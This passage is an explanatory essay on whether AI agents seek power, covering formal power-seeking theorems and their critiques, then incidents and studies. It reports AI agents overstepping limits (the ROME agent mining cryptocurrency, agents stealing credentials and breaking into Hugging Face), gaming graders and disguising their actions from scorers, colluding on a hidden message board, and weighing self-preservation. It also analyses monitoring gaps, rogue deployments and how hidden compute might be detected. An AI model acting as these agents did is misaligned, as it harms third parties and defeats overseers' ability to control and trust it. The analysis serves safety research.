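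Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal. They assume only that changing a setting, such as the agent's reward function, can redirect its choices. Suppose an agent playing Pac-Man can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and chooses whichever outcome has the highest score. With scores of 10 for death, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple, it dies. Swapping the score for death with either of the others makes it live, so each setting that leads to death has two counterparts that lead to survival. The same reasoning covers a crude agent whose setting is a number from 1 to 6 and which dies only if the number is 1, but not an agent that dies whatever the setting.

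The theorems also quantify "most". If *n* different swaps each turn any setting that leads to one kind of outcome into a distinct setting that leads to the other, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the second kind as to the first. At the robot's fork, *n* is 3, which again gives 3/4.

Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be easier to redirect. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an older learning algorithm called DQN never leaves the first room, so rewards for treasure elsewhere cannot influence it. Go-Explore, a stronger explorer, can find the treasure, so changing the rewards can send it there. Similarly, changing the goal of an agent too weak to prevent its own shutdown cannot make it do so. But "most settings" is still a count of possibilities, and Turner and Tadepalli include aligned systems among the cases where their results are no cause for concern,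 such as a robotic mapmaker that people want to keep itself running.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) took training into account in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They consider only goals for which the agent's behaviour during training was the best possible. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The agent's behaviour fit both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. In an earlier experiment, when researchers moved the coin, an agent ignored it and ran to the end.

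Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a situation it has never met, where it can shut down or carry on. The rewards a goal gives to unfamiliar states don't affect how well it fits the training, so shuffling them gives other goals that fit equally well. If the agent could reach and keep revisiting *n* suitable states, at least *n* of every *n* + 1 such goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is again 3/4 when *n* is 3.

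The result rests on many assumptions, which the authors state. The agent must learn a goal, and training must pick that goal at random from those that fit its training. Rewards are never negative, and the agent cares a great deal about the future. The agent cannot reach any state from training once it is in the new situation. In the model, it also collects the reward for shutdown only once but can collect the reward for other states each time it revisits them, which biases the comparison against shutdown from the start.

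The random choice of goal is the hardest of these assumptions to accept. The CoinRun agent kept doing what had worked in training rather than pursuing an arbitrary new goal. Training narrows the range of likely goals even for situations it never covers, and the theorem does not show which goals remain likely.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024) raised five objections to this work in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. His 2026 paper keeps two of them and adds another.

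Thorstad begins with what he calls premise shifting. Turner and colleagues prove a result about open options and shutdown, not Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and they link that result to accumulating resources only by a conjecture. Having more power in their sense only means being better placed to achieve a goal, which could be to save the whales. Drawing on Gallow, Thorstad adds that disempowering people might even close off some of an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

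One can reply that resistance to shutdown matters in itself, because switching a machine off is the obvious remedy when it misbehaves, and an agent that can prevent this may make a modest error in its goals permanent. Thorstad agrees that avoiding shutdown belongs in the argument for disempowerment, but he puts it at a later stage, after something else has given the agent a harmful goal. He is right that the theorems do not show that an agent would have such a goal.

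Thorstad also raises a "wise fool" problem. The agents in these arguments are supposed to be clever enough to overpower humanity, yet they are modeled with simple tools from reinforcement learning that psychologists consider inadequate even for human thought. This objection seems to mistake the purpose of the models. A Markov decision process describes the problem an agent faces, and an agent with much more complex thoughts could still have to choose between the closet and the landing. Turner and Tadepalli's results cover any choice that depends on the expected utility of outcomes, however the agent reasons. The objection is stronger against attaching rewards to single states. Many human values concern how a result came about, such as whether someone kept a promise, and a state can capture that only if it records what led up to it.

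He objects that the agents in these models are amoral, with no moral understanding or motivation, whereas existing AI systems already reproduce many human moral judgements. The theorems do not exclude moral agents, however. A robot that would never hurt anyone also has a reward function, one with very low rewards for states in which people get hurt. The theorems count this function with the others but give it no extra weight, which leads to a more serious problem.

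Thorstad calls that problem designer neutrality. The theorems treat every arrangement of rewards alike, whereas developers try to choose good ones. He thinks the theorems show at most that developers should use some judgement. In the universe of binary digits, for instance, developers could give heavy weight to the region where people live. But the agent would then fill that region with 1s, which is good for the people there only if they want 1s. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* also acknowledges that designers try to specify good rewards, and answers that this may be difficult. But as Thorstad points out, that difficulty needs a separate argument, which the theorem doesn't provide.

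The objection Thorstad added in 2026 goes further. An agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled versions of them, so we can't learn much about what it will do by counting shuffled versions. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options makes far more of the shuffled versions criminal, but it doesn't make him any more dangerous.

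The best defense of counting possible goals is that it makes sense where training has left the agent's values open, as Krakovna and Kramar suppose. Thorstad grew up among people who disapproved of robbing old ladies, but no AI system has had comparable practice at deciding whether to let people shut it down once it is powerful enough to refuse. Still, his upbringing would also guide him in unfamiliar situations, and training may do something similar for an AI. The theorems give a reasonable starting estimate for someone who knows nothing about how an agent got its goals. We know a fair amount about how today's systems got theirs, and we should give that knowledge more weight than the count.

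Finally, Thorstad doubts that the threat would survive simple fixes. He suggests replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. If agents would behave that way, developers have an easy way to make them safe. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour, which also undermines the original result about shutdown.

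Splitting the closet according to its lighting has the same effect on a smaller scale. A defender should probably accept that an agent would see through Dreamland, and reply that what counts is how many outcomes differ in ways that matter to its goal. For a goal about the outside world, very many outcomes in that world differ in such ways, but hardly any ways of counting sheep do. On that view, most such goals would still favour avoiding both shutdown and Dreamland. This preserves the conclusion only for agents with goals about the outside world, and the mathematics cannot show that training will produce such agents.

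### Turner's change of mind

Turner came to think that the work on optimal policies had a different flaw, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo had pointed out in an online exchange. Ngo thought it was misguided to reason about optimal policies at all. A human who was optimal for reproduction would have the best possible arrangement of neurons and would probably be born already knowing an enormous amount, and we can't learn anything from that about how actual people behave. Working out an optimal policy in a world as complicated as ours would take infinite computing power. Ngo compared such policies to a cheat sheet, which can match a skilled person's answers in very simple cases but involves no skill.

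Turner at first defended the approach as an ordinary simplification, like a physicist's spherical cow, and argued that researchers could add the complications later. Ngo answered that some simplifications describe a different phenomenon. Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right, and that not listening had been a serious error that made the work much less useful.

Turner still thinks we can learn something interesting from the theorems about goals that an agent represents internally and uses to plan, as opposed to the reward function that developers use in training. On this reading, the end states at the fork are whatever categories the agent plans with, which fits the answer to Dreamland. To apply the theorems to a particular system, we would then first have to find out whether it has such goals and what they are about.

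Ngo objected to the method, but he too expects misaligned systems to seek power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which he co-wrote, argues that a system with broad, misaligned goals would behave well while it expected people to penalise bad behaviour. This would earn it high rewards, so training would reinforce the goals behind its good behaviour. Once it noticed that training was over, it would seek power more directly. The argument assumes that the system has broad goals and can tell training from deployment, but it doesn't assume that the system is optimal.

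### Optimal agents and real ones

An optimal policy in a Markov decision process fully accounts for the result of every action, or for the exact odds of each result when chance is involved. Turner and colleagues caution that in real tasks the agent often can't see the whole situation, and that trained systems are rarely optimal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their agent is more or less omniscient. It is also outside the universe it acts on, so nothing in that universe can damage it unless a special rule is added, which makes self-preservation awkward to describe.

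Turner and Tadepalli's extension helps with agents that are not optimal, but an agent still has to discover an option before a change in rewards can steer it there. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* illustrates the problem with two positions. The first leads to two end states that are both easy to find. The second leads to three, but two of those can each be reached only through a single action hidden among more possibilities than anyone could try. The formula gives the second position more power, but a real agent exploring by trial and error can do more from the first. The appendix compares this to a lottery, where some policy would pick the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win.

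They therefore suggest a second measure, which replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows. Under that measure, an agent can gain power just by learning what its actions do.

Options are also worth having only if the agent will choose well among them later. If the robot at the fork knows that it will pick a door at random once it reaches the landing, it should compare the closet with the average of the three rooms instead of the best one, and the chance that going right is optimal falls from 75% to 50%. Its reason to prefer more options therefore depends on predicting its own behaviour, which no agent can do completely.

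## What AI agents have done so far, and how it came to light

Mathematics cannot settle which goals a system gets from training, so the evidence has to come from trained systems. Some comes from tests where researchers put a language model in a tempting situation and read what it writes. The rest comes from incidents where agents took computing power, passwords or access that nobody had offered them, and people then had to work out what was happening.

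### A test with 76 temptations

InstrumentalEval is a set of 76 written tasks that give a language model the chance to behave roughly as Omohundro predicted, by evading shutdown, breaking into computer systems, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to share its developers' aims, or deceiving people. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used these tasks to test whether reinforcement learning makes such behaviour more common. One might expect it to, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding, and staying in operation or gaining access often helps it succeed.

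Alparslan and colleagues tested OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers released copies saved at many points during its training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally practised on problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics and coding. This last stage is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the "RLVR" in the paper's title. The researchers gave the same 76 tasks to 16 of the copies. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each response from 0 to 1 for instrumental reasoning, and responses that scored at least 0.5 were counted as showing it.

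| Point in training | Responses that counted as instrumental |
| --- | --- |
| After imitating examples | 25.0% |
| After learning from comparisons | 38.2% |
| 200 steps into reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| 800 steps in | 22.4% |
| Finished model | 11.8% |

Reinforcement learning first raised the rate of instrumental responses, then brought it well below where it had started. Between the first copy and the last, 13 tasks stopped producing an instrumental response and three started. The paper gives two p-values for the drop in scores, 0.015 in its summary and 0.009 in its results, both significant by the usual threshold. The average score fell less steeply than the rate, from 0.30 to 0.22, so some responses probably fell only just below the cut-off. A larger version of the model showed a similar drop, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

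The exact percentages are not very reliable. When a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the same responses, its judgments matched GPT-4o's about 69% of the time on average and only 55% at the peak, which is not much better than chance.

A common objection to tests like this is that the prompts encourage the behaviour. A model that reads a story in which humans stand between it and its goal may just continue the story. Alparslan and colleagues labelled 41 of the tasks as harmfully worded and 44 as presenting humans as an obstacle. Differences in framing explained about 15% of the variation in scores, and the drop between the first copy and the last remained after they controlled for harmful wording.

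This is decent evidence that the model did not just become less sensitive to lurid prompts. But it doesn't show how often the model would do any of these things unprompted, because all 76 tasks prompt for them in some way. The model also only had to write an answer. Writing about copying itself to another computer is much easier than doing it and, as the paper notes, does not establish that the model has a corresponding goal.

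### ROME and the firewall

*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an AI agent called ROME, describes an incident in which the agent did things nobody had asked it to do. ROME is an open-source agent for software tasks, built by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. Its training included practice in sandboxes where it could run commands and code. Early one morning the team met urgently because Alibaba Cloud's firewall had flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The servers were probing the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining.

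The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team compared the times of the firewall alerts with its records of the agent's training, and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic. It had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and used some of the chips provided for training to mine cryptocurrency. It had not been asked to do either, and its tasks could be completed without them.

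The trace was visible from the start, but identifying its cause took longer because a more familiar explanation was available, as with the office accountant and the £900 cloud bill. The first warning came from an ordinary security product, not from the measurements the team used to follow the agent's progress in training. The product would have raised the same alert about a human intruder.

It is much less clear why the agent did this. *Let It Flow* calls the events "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, but the team identified no further goal the money could have served. Mining also took computing power away from the agent's own training.

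Another possible explanation is that the agent ran infected software without recognising it. The team drew material for its training tasks from more than 20,000 code repositories, and criminals hide mining programs in software that other people install. The traffic from such a program would still coincide with the agent's use of tools. However, this explanation fits less well with the team's statement that the agent both set up the outside connection and used it.

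The agent may also have been imitating the many accounts on the internet of people hijacking servers to mine cryptocurrency. It could have started copying what they describe while trying out commands. Training could then have strengthened the habit whenever the episode scored well, even if the mining contributed nothing to the score. This seems at least as likely as a plan to make money. The team quotes none of the agent's reasoning in its account, so outsiders have little basis for choosing between the explanations. The incident is still good evidence that an agent can take resources without anyone asking it to.

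### From a missing file to Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 is much more fully documented. Agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates many of the events to the minute. METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI models, published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which concentrates on what the agents wrote to themselves and to each other. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' activity.

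On 12 May an agent in training needed a protein database that it could not reach, so it left a note in an internal store of software that many agents shared. The note read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this the next day and began to add their own, and the store gradually became a message board. By 26 May some agents had used the store to reach the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access.

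On 26 June, agents taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the store. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents carried on for another week, until the volume of their activity brought the store down late on 4 July. While restoring it, OpenAI discovered that the agents had stolen administrator rights. It rebuilt the store, blocked the flaw the agents had used, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

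By the end of 8 July the agents had both internet access and a message board again. According to METR, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 joined the new board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had exposed online, and shared them. About 700 agents then took part in the attack. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its usual safeguards switched off for the test.

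Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of language models that sort real warnings from noise in its security data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly attributed the attack to a system of autonomous AI agents. The company had reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, but it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its data was safe.

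On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym. They did not yet connect it with Hugging Face. While clearing up the next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at a security conference, OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it already had. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's software store. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

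### Where the time went

The incident left many traces, and people noticed several of them. To respond in time, somebody had to see a trace, attribute it correctly and act on it soon enough. Different steps failed at different points, which caused the delays.

| Date | What people saw | Did they attribute it correctly? | Did they act in time? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May to late May | Nothing | No | No |
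| Late May | An agent on the message board, and forbidden internet access | Yes | No |
| 27 June | Scanning of the research network | Yes, to ExploitGym | No, the test continued |
| 4–5 July | An outage, then stolen administrator rights | Largely | Partly, but tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–16 July | An intrusion, seen by Hugging Face | To AI agents, but not to OpenAI's | Hugging Face shut them out, after they had taken data |
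| 19–20 July | Unusual account activity, then the shared credentials | Yes | Too late for Hugging Face |

The link was discovered 69 days after the first message. Nobody seems to have noticed anything for about the first two weeks, but somebody at OpenAI had seen an agent using the message board roughly 55 days before the link was discovered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had both missed warning signs and failed to act on them, and the failure to act accounts for more of the delay.

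The decision on 27 June is the clearest case. The alert worked, and the responders found its source, but they let the test continue. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym tested hacking, so everyone expected activity that looked like hacking. Anyone who accepted the first alert as a normal part of the test would have found it easier to accept the next, as the accountant did with the cloud bills.

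The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but OpenAI reports that the leaders in charge of incident response on 5 and 6 July were not aware of its existence and significance. They repaired the store as they might have after any break-in. However, the research model had trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet, and the repair did not address what the model might have learned. Its agents set up another board the day after the tests resumed.

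Nobody at OpenAI noticed the break-in itself for more than a week. Hugging Face noticed it within days but could not tell whose agents were responsible. OpenAI knew that its agents had recently broken through internal controls, but the two companies connected this to the break-in only because of a routine request about stolen credentials. An intruder that used neither company's credentials might have gone unidentified for much longer.

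The events of 19 July also show how little time there can be to respond. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Five and a half hours is fairly quick for a human organisation on a Sunday, but in the meantime the agents had read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from the cloud storage where OpenAI kept them.

The agents' own traffic brought down the store on 4 July. They depended on it for their messages and their route to the internet, so the outage didn't help them, and it led directly to the discovery of their administrator rights. The outage was probably a side effect that no agent foresaw. Each agent added only a little to the load, and none was well placed to work out the total.

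### What better monitoring would have caught

OpenAI now uses automated monitors to read the reasoning that its models write as they work. It estimates that this system, had it been running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for, but a monitor could plausibly have noticed something. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the others, and OpenAI found that the agents were highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the test's scorer.

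OpenAI already had an alert two weeks before the attack, so an earlier alert would not have been enough either. A bigger change is that staff should now pause an activity when the monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert on 27 June came from a different tool, but it was not false, and the same rule would have stopped the test that day. How well the rule works will depend on how staff use it after false alerts have made them pause a few expensive experiments.

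The records that monitors rely on are also in some doubt. OpenAI reports that agents tried to manipulate their records, but it observed no attempt that affected what its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which agents had disguised some of their actions. All the examples it found were obvious, small-scale tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and METR could not rule out that it had missed better disguises.

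Some of METR's counts could be wrong, because AI agents did most of the analysis. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, some of which made errors that went unnoticed for a while. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled them. The broad picture is probably right, because the message board survives and OpenAI reached a similar account.

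### Why the agents wanted access

Each ExploitGym task asks an agent to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks that none of its models had solved. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to end up on the message board the longer they could work on a task.

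According to METR, the agents worked out within hours how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that a scorer would examine how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in their flags. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to fool the scorer they expected, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that scorer worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on a search for ready-made solutions. METR's explanation seems better for the agents that already believed their tasks were impossible, since they had no reason to expect that a genuine solution existed.

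All this looks a good deal like instrumental convergence. Internet access, passwords, administrator rights, other people's computers and the help of other agents are useful for many purposes, and the agents went after all of them without being told to. Agents with quite different tasks sought outside access, including those that wanted the protein file and those taking the hacking test. Four days before the first message, an agent that had to fill in a spreadsheet also tried to get onto the internet through the same store, because its task depended on documents it could not open.

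The agents' interest in access also depended on how useful it was. The agent that organised much of the work on the board hoped that Hugging Face's computers might have some connection with the programs it was supposed to break into. It assigned other agents to look for one, and when they found none it seemed to lose interest in the attack, although its transcript ends soon afterwards. An agent that valued access for its own sake would have had less reason to lose interest.

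OpenAI instead attributes the behaviour to reward hacking (getting the rewarded result without doing the task as intended) combined with persistence on impossible tasks. It found examples in the training of the models involved. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it exactly and received a reward. Another had to make a social media post show a particular time, which the site did not let it set, so it took control of the computer it was working on and changed the time. The rate of such probing rose during one of the training runs behind the research model. On this view, the agents were repeating what had worked before, much as the CoinRun agent kept running to the end of the level.

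These explanations are more compatible than they seem. Reward hacking explains how the models acquired the habit of seeking extra access, and instrumental convergence explains why extra access helped with so many tasks. They imply different behaviour when a task is easy. If the agents had wanted access because it is useful in general, those with solvable tasks should have gathered it too. Some may have, but the great majority of the agents that OpenAI launched never joined the board, and the discussion there was overwhelmingly about tasks that no model had solved. Many of the agents that never joined also had less time to work. For an agent with a short, solvable task, as for Gallow's milk-fetcher, gathering resources is only a detour. The evidence therefore supports a limited form of instrumental convergence, in which agents seek more access when something blocks their task.

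The agents' behavior offers little support for self-preservation. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, so that others could learn from the result. Bostrom's point about the survival of copies only partly explains this, because the agents had different tasks to pass. Some volunteers had little to lose, since their time was nearly up or they believed they had already spoiled their chances. But METR also found a general inclination to help "peers", and OpenAI thinks this carried over from training in which it allowed agents to work together. Other agents put their own results first. One proposed an experiment for the common good, prepared to take part in it, and withdrew shortly before finishing because it judged the risk to its own task too high. It is hard to find a single final goal that fits all these agents.

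METR reports that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. This supports the doubt about Thorstad's chat with GPT-4o, since an agent can evidently recognise the right answer and still act against it, at least when many others are already doing so. But the agents were trying to get a passing mark, and nothing in the record suggests that they wanted lasting control over people. In Thorstad's terms, the incident is evidence for Goal Pursuit but provides little evidence about Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

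It is also uncertain how easily developers can remove the tendency. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce the models' tendency to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold. This is compatible with Omohundro's view of drives and suggests that this one may be easy to counteract. But the ExploitGym instructions had already required the agents to use only the specified flaw, and the agents went to great lengths to get around that. The effect of instructions may depend on whether they forbid a shortcut on one task or set out more generally what an agent must leave alone.

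OpenAI's experience seems to contradict the test of OLMo-3, in which reinforcement learning eventually made instrumental responses rarer. The difference may be because OLMo-3 was trained on problems where software checked its answers, while OpenAI's agents were trained with tools on working computers, where breaking the rules could earn a reward. If so, the effect of reinforcement learning depends heavily on whether breaking the rules is rewarded during training. The two studies also measured different things in very different models, so the comparison supports only tentative conclusions.

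### Could a rogue deployment start and last?

A few months earlier, METR had examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running on their own without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, also assessed whether such a deployment could withstand security measures and monitoring. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI.

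METR grouped the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that AI agents in February and March plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

Some of the evidence came from a person acting as the AI. *Landmark new METR report*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, describes how a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic with instructions to imagine being an evil version of Claude and launch a rogue deployment without getting caught. Such an exercise is good for finding weaknesses in a company's defences, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a model could or would exploit them.

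"Plausibly" is a cautious word, and the process gave the public only a partial view. Any company could have dropped out silently before approving the release of its information, and companies could redact private details. METR also admitted that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, partly to protect its working relationships, but it stood by its conclusions.

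The Hugging Face incident does not quite fit the definition of a rogue deployment. OpenAI launched the agents itself and expected them to be running, but they lacked permission for most of what they did. The agents were not robust as a group either. Many of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

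On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found material left behind from the earlier break-in and used it to regain administrator rights over OpenAI's software store. No agent had to keep running or copy itself elsewhere, because OpenAI was still running ExploitGym, and each new run supplied more agents that could pick up where the last ones had stopped.

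## The traces left by computing power

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mainly on machines that OpenAI was already powering and cooling. A system seeking far more computing power would have to find it somewhere, and computers turn electricity into heat, a trace that no software can delete. Whether that heat could reveal the system depends mainly on how many computers it uses and whether people already expect them to be busy.

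### From electricity to heat

Nearly all the electricity a computer chip draws becomes heat, because the chip moves nothing and stores almost no energy. More efficient chips do more calculations with each unit of energy, but that energy still becomes heat. Anyone who wants to hide a large computer therefore also has to hide a large power supply and cooling system.

Researchers often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, multiples of the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The chip alone draws up to 700 watts, but the processors, memory and fans in its server also draw power. According to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.28 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW). Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater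 Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put the total nearer 150 MW because they also count the network equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use a rounder figure of 1 MW per 1,000 H100-equivalents, which is accurate enough for comparing sites of very different sizes.

The figure also varies with the hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that maps the largest AI data centres, estimates that the computing equipment at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis draws 946 megawatts and provides 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.85 kilowatts each. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws slightly more power but provides only 818,000, or about 1.27 kilowatts each.

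Heat can escape notice if it spreads out enough. Teague and colleagues calculated this for a cluster of computers on the seabed, using the formula

$$\Delta T=\frac{P}{c\,v\,w\,d}$$

Here $\Delta T$ is the rise in water temperature, $P$ is the heat the cluster gives off, $c$ is the energy needed to warm a cubic metre of water by one degree, $v$ is the speed of the current, $w$ is the width of the cluster, and $d$ is the depth of water that the heat mixes into. A 150 MW cluster in a nearly still lake would warm the water by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer, when only the top layer mixes. In most open coastal water, even 200 MW would change the temperature by less than it varies naturally, so a satellite could not pick out the heat.

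### What images show

Data centres on land are easier to study, and Epoch AI's method shows how much people can learn from images when nobody is trying to hide the site. Epoch usually starts with a news report, a company announcement or a database. The *New York Times*, for example, alerted the group to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. Epoch's analysts searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

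The analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. They then estimate its power from the cooling equipment:

$$\text{computing power}=\frac{\text{capacity of each cooling unit}\times\text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling-water flow listed in a permit implies about 212 MW.

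Other estimates are less exact. Where Epoch AI could check its model's estimates against another figure, they were between 77% and 118% of it. Its analysts first estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because they had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. A standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, yet it has no obvious fans outside.

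As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its map covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably not secret, since the group concentrates on large sites, mostly in the United States. It warns that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a lot of capacity. Still, a well-equipped team with access to public permits and companies that talk openly about their sites has probably located only about half of the world's AI computing capacity.

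Satellite and aerial images work better for checking a known site than for finding an unknown one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds satellite images most useful during construction. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. At the first Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines where xAI had permits for 15. Residents complained, and xAI began to remove the extra turbines. This is a rare case where people saw a trace, attributed it correctly and got a response, but somebody had commissioned the flight to look at that site.

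In practice, satellites seem able to identify data centres only above about 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a 10 MW facility needs large chillers or cooling towers but fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so an array of towers beside a small building looks unusual. A 1 MW facility can use the same kind of chillers as hospitals and supermarkets. At 0.1 MW, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. An image classifier they cite found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better.

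Thermal images can show that a site is running, which ordinary photographs often cannot, and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images taken by drones for this purpose. Satellite thermal images are much coarser, with each Landsat 8 pixel covering about 100 metres, and cloud blocks the view. Both drone and satellite thermal images reveal less if the computers are underground or in a building that would be warm anyway.

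### Electricity records, chip records and informants

Utilities' records show how much power a site draws and when. Most commercial buildings use much less at night, while a data centre draws power steadily around the clock. A utility can easily see a steady 10 MW load, but that doesn't prove the site is running AI. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, paper mills and large hospitals have similar loads, and that US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some with far larger loads. A 1 MW load could also come from a hotel or a cold-storage warehouse. Investigators also need the utility's cooperation, which a government could block to hide its own project. A site that generates its own power would not appear in the records, though its turbines might appear in photographs, as they did in Memphis.

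Chip records show who bought the hardware, so inspectors don't have to recognise a data centre from its building. Only a few companies can make the parts of an advanced AI chip. Three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory, and one, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore preferred tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. In principle, tracking works at any scale because inspectors can follow each chip from the factory.

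Many chips went on sale before anyone tracked them this way. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think researchers could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but the heat from such a cluster suggests the limit is lower. A million H100s in one place would draw about 1.3 gigawatts, more than the computing equipment at any site on Epoch AI's map. Whoever had them would almost certainly need to spread them out, and a hundred sites of 10,000 chips would be harder to find. Smuggling also makes the records less reliable, as would a shift to consumer chips that nobody tracks.

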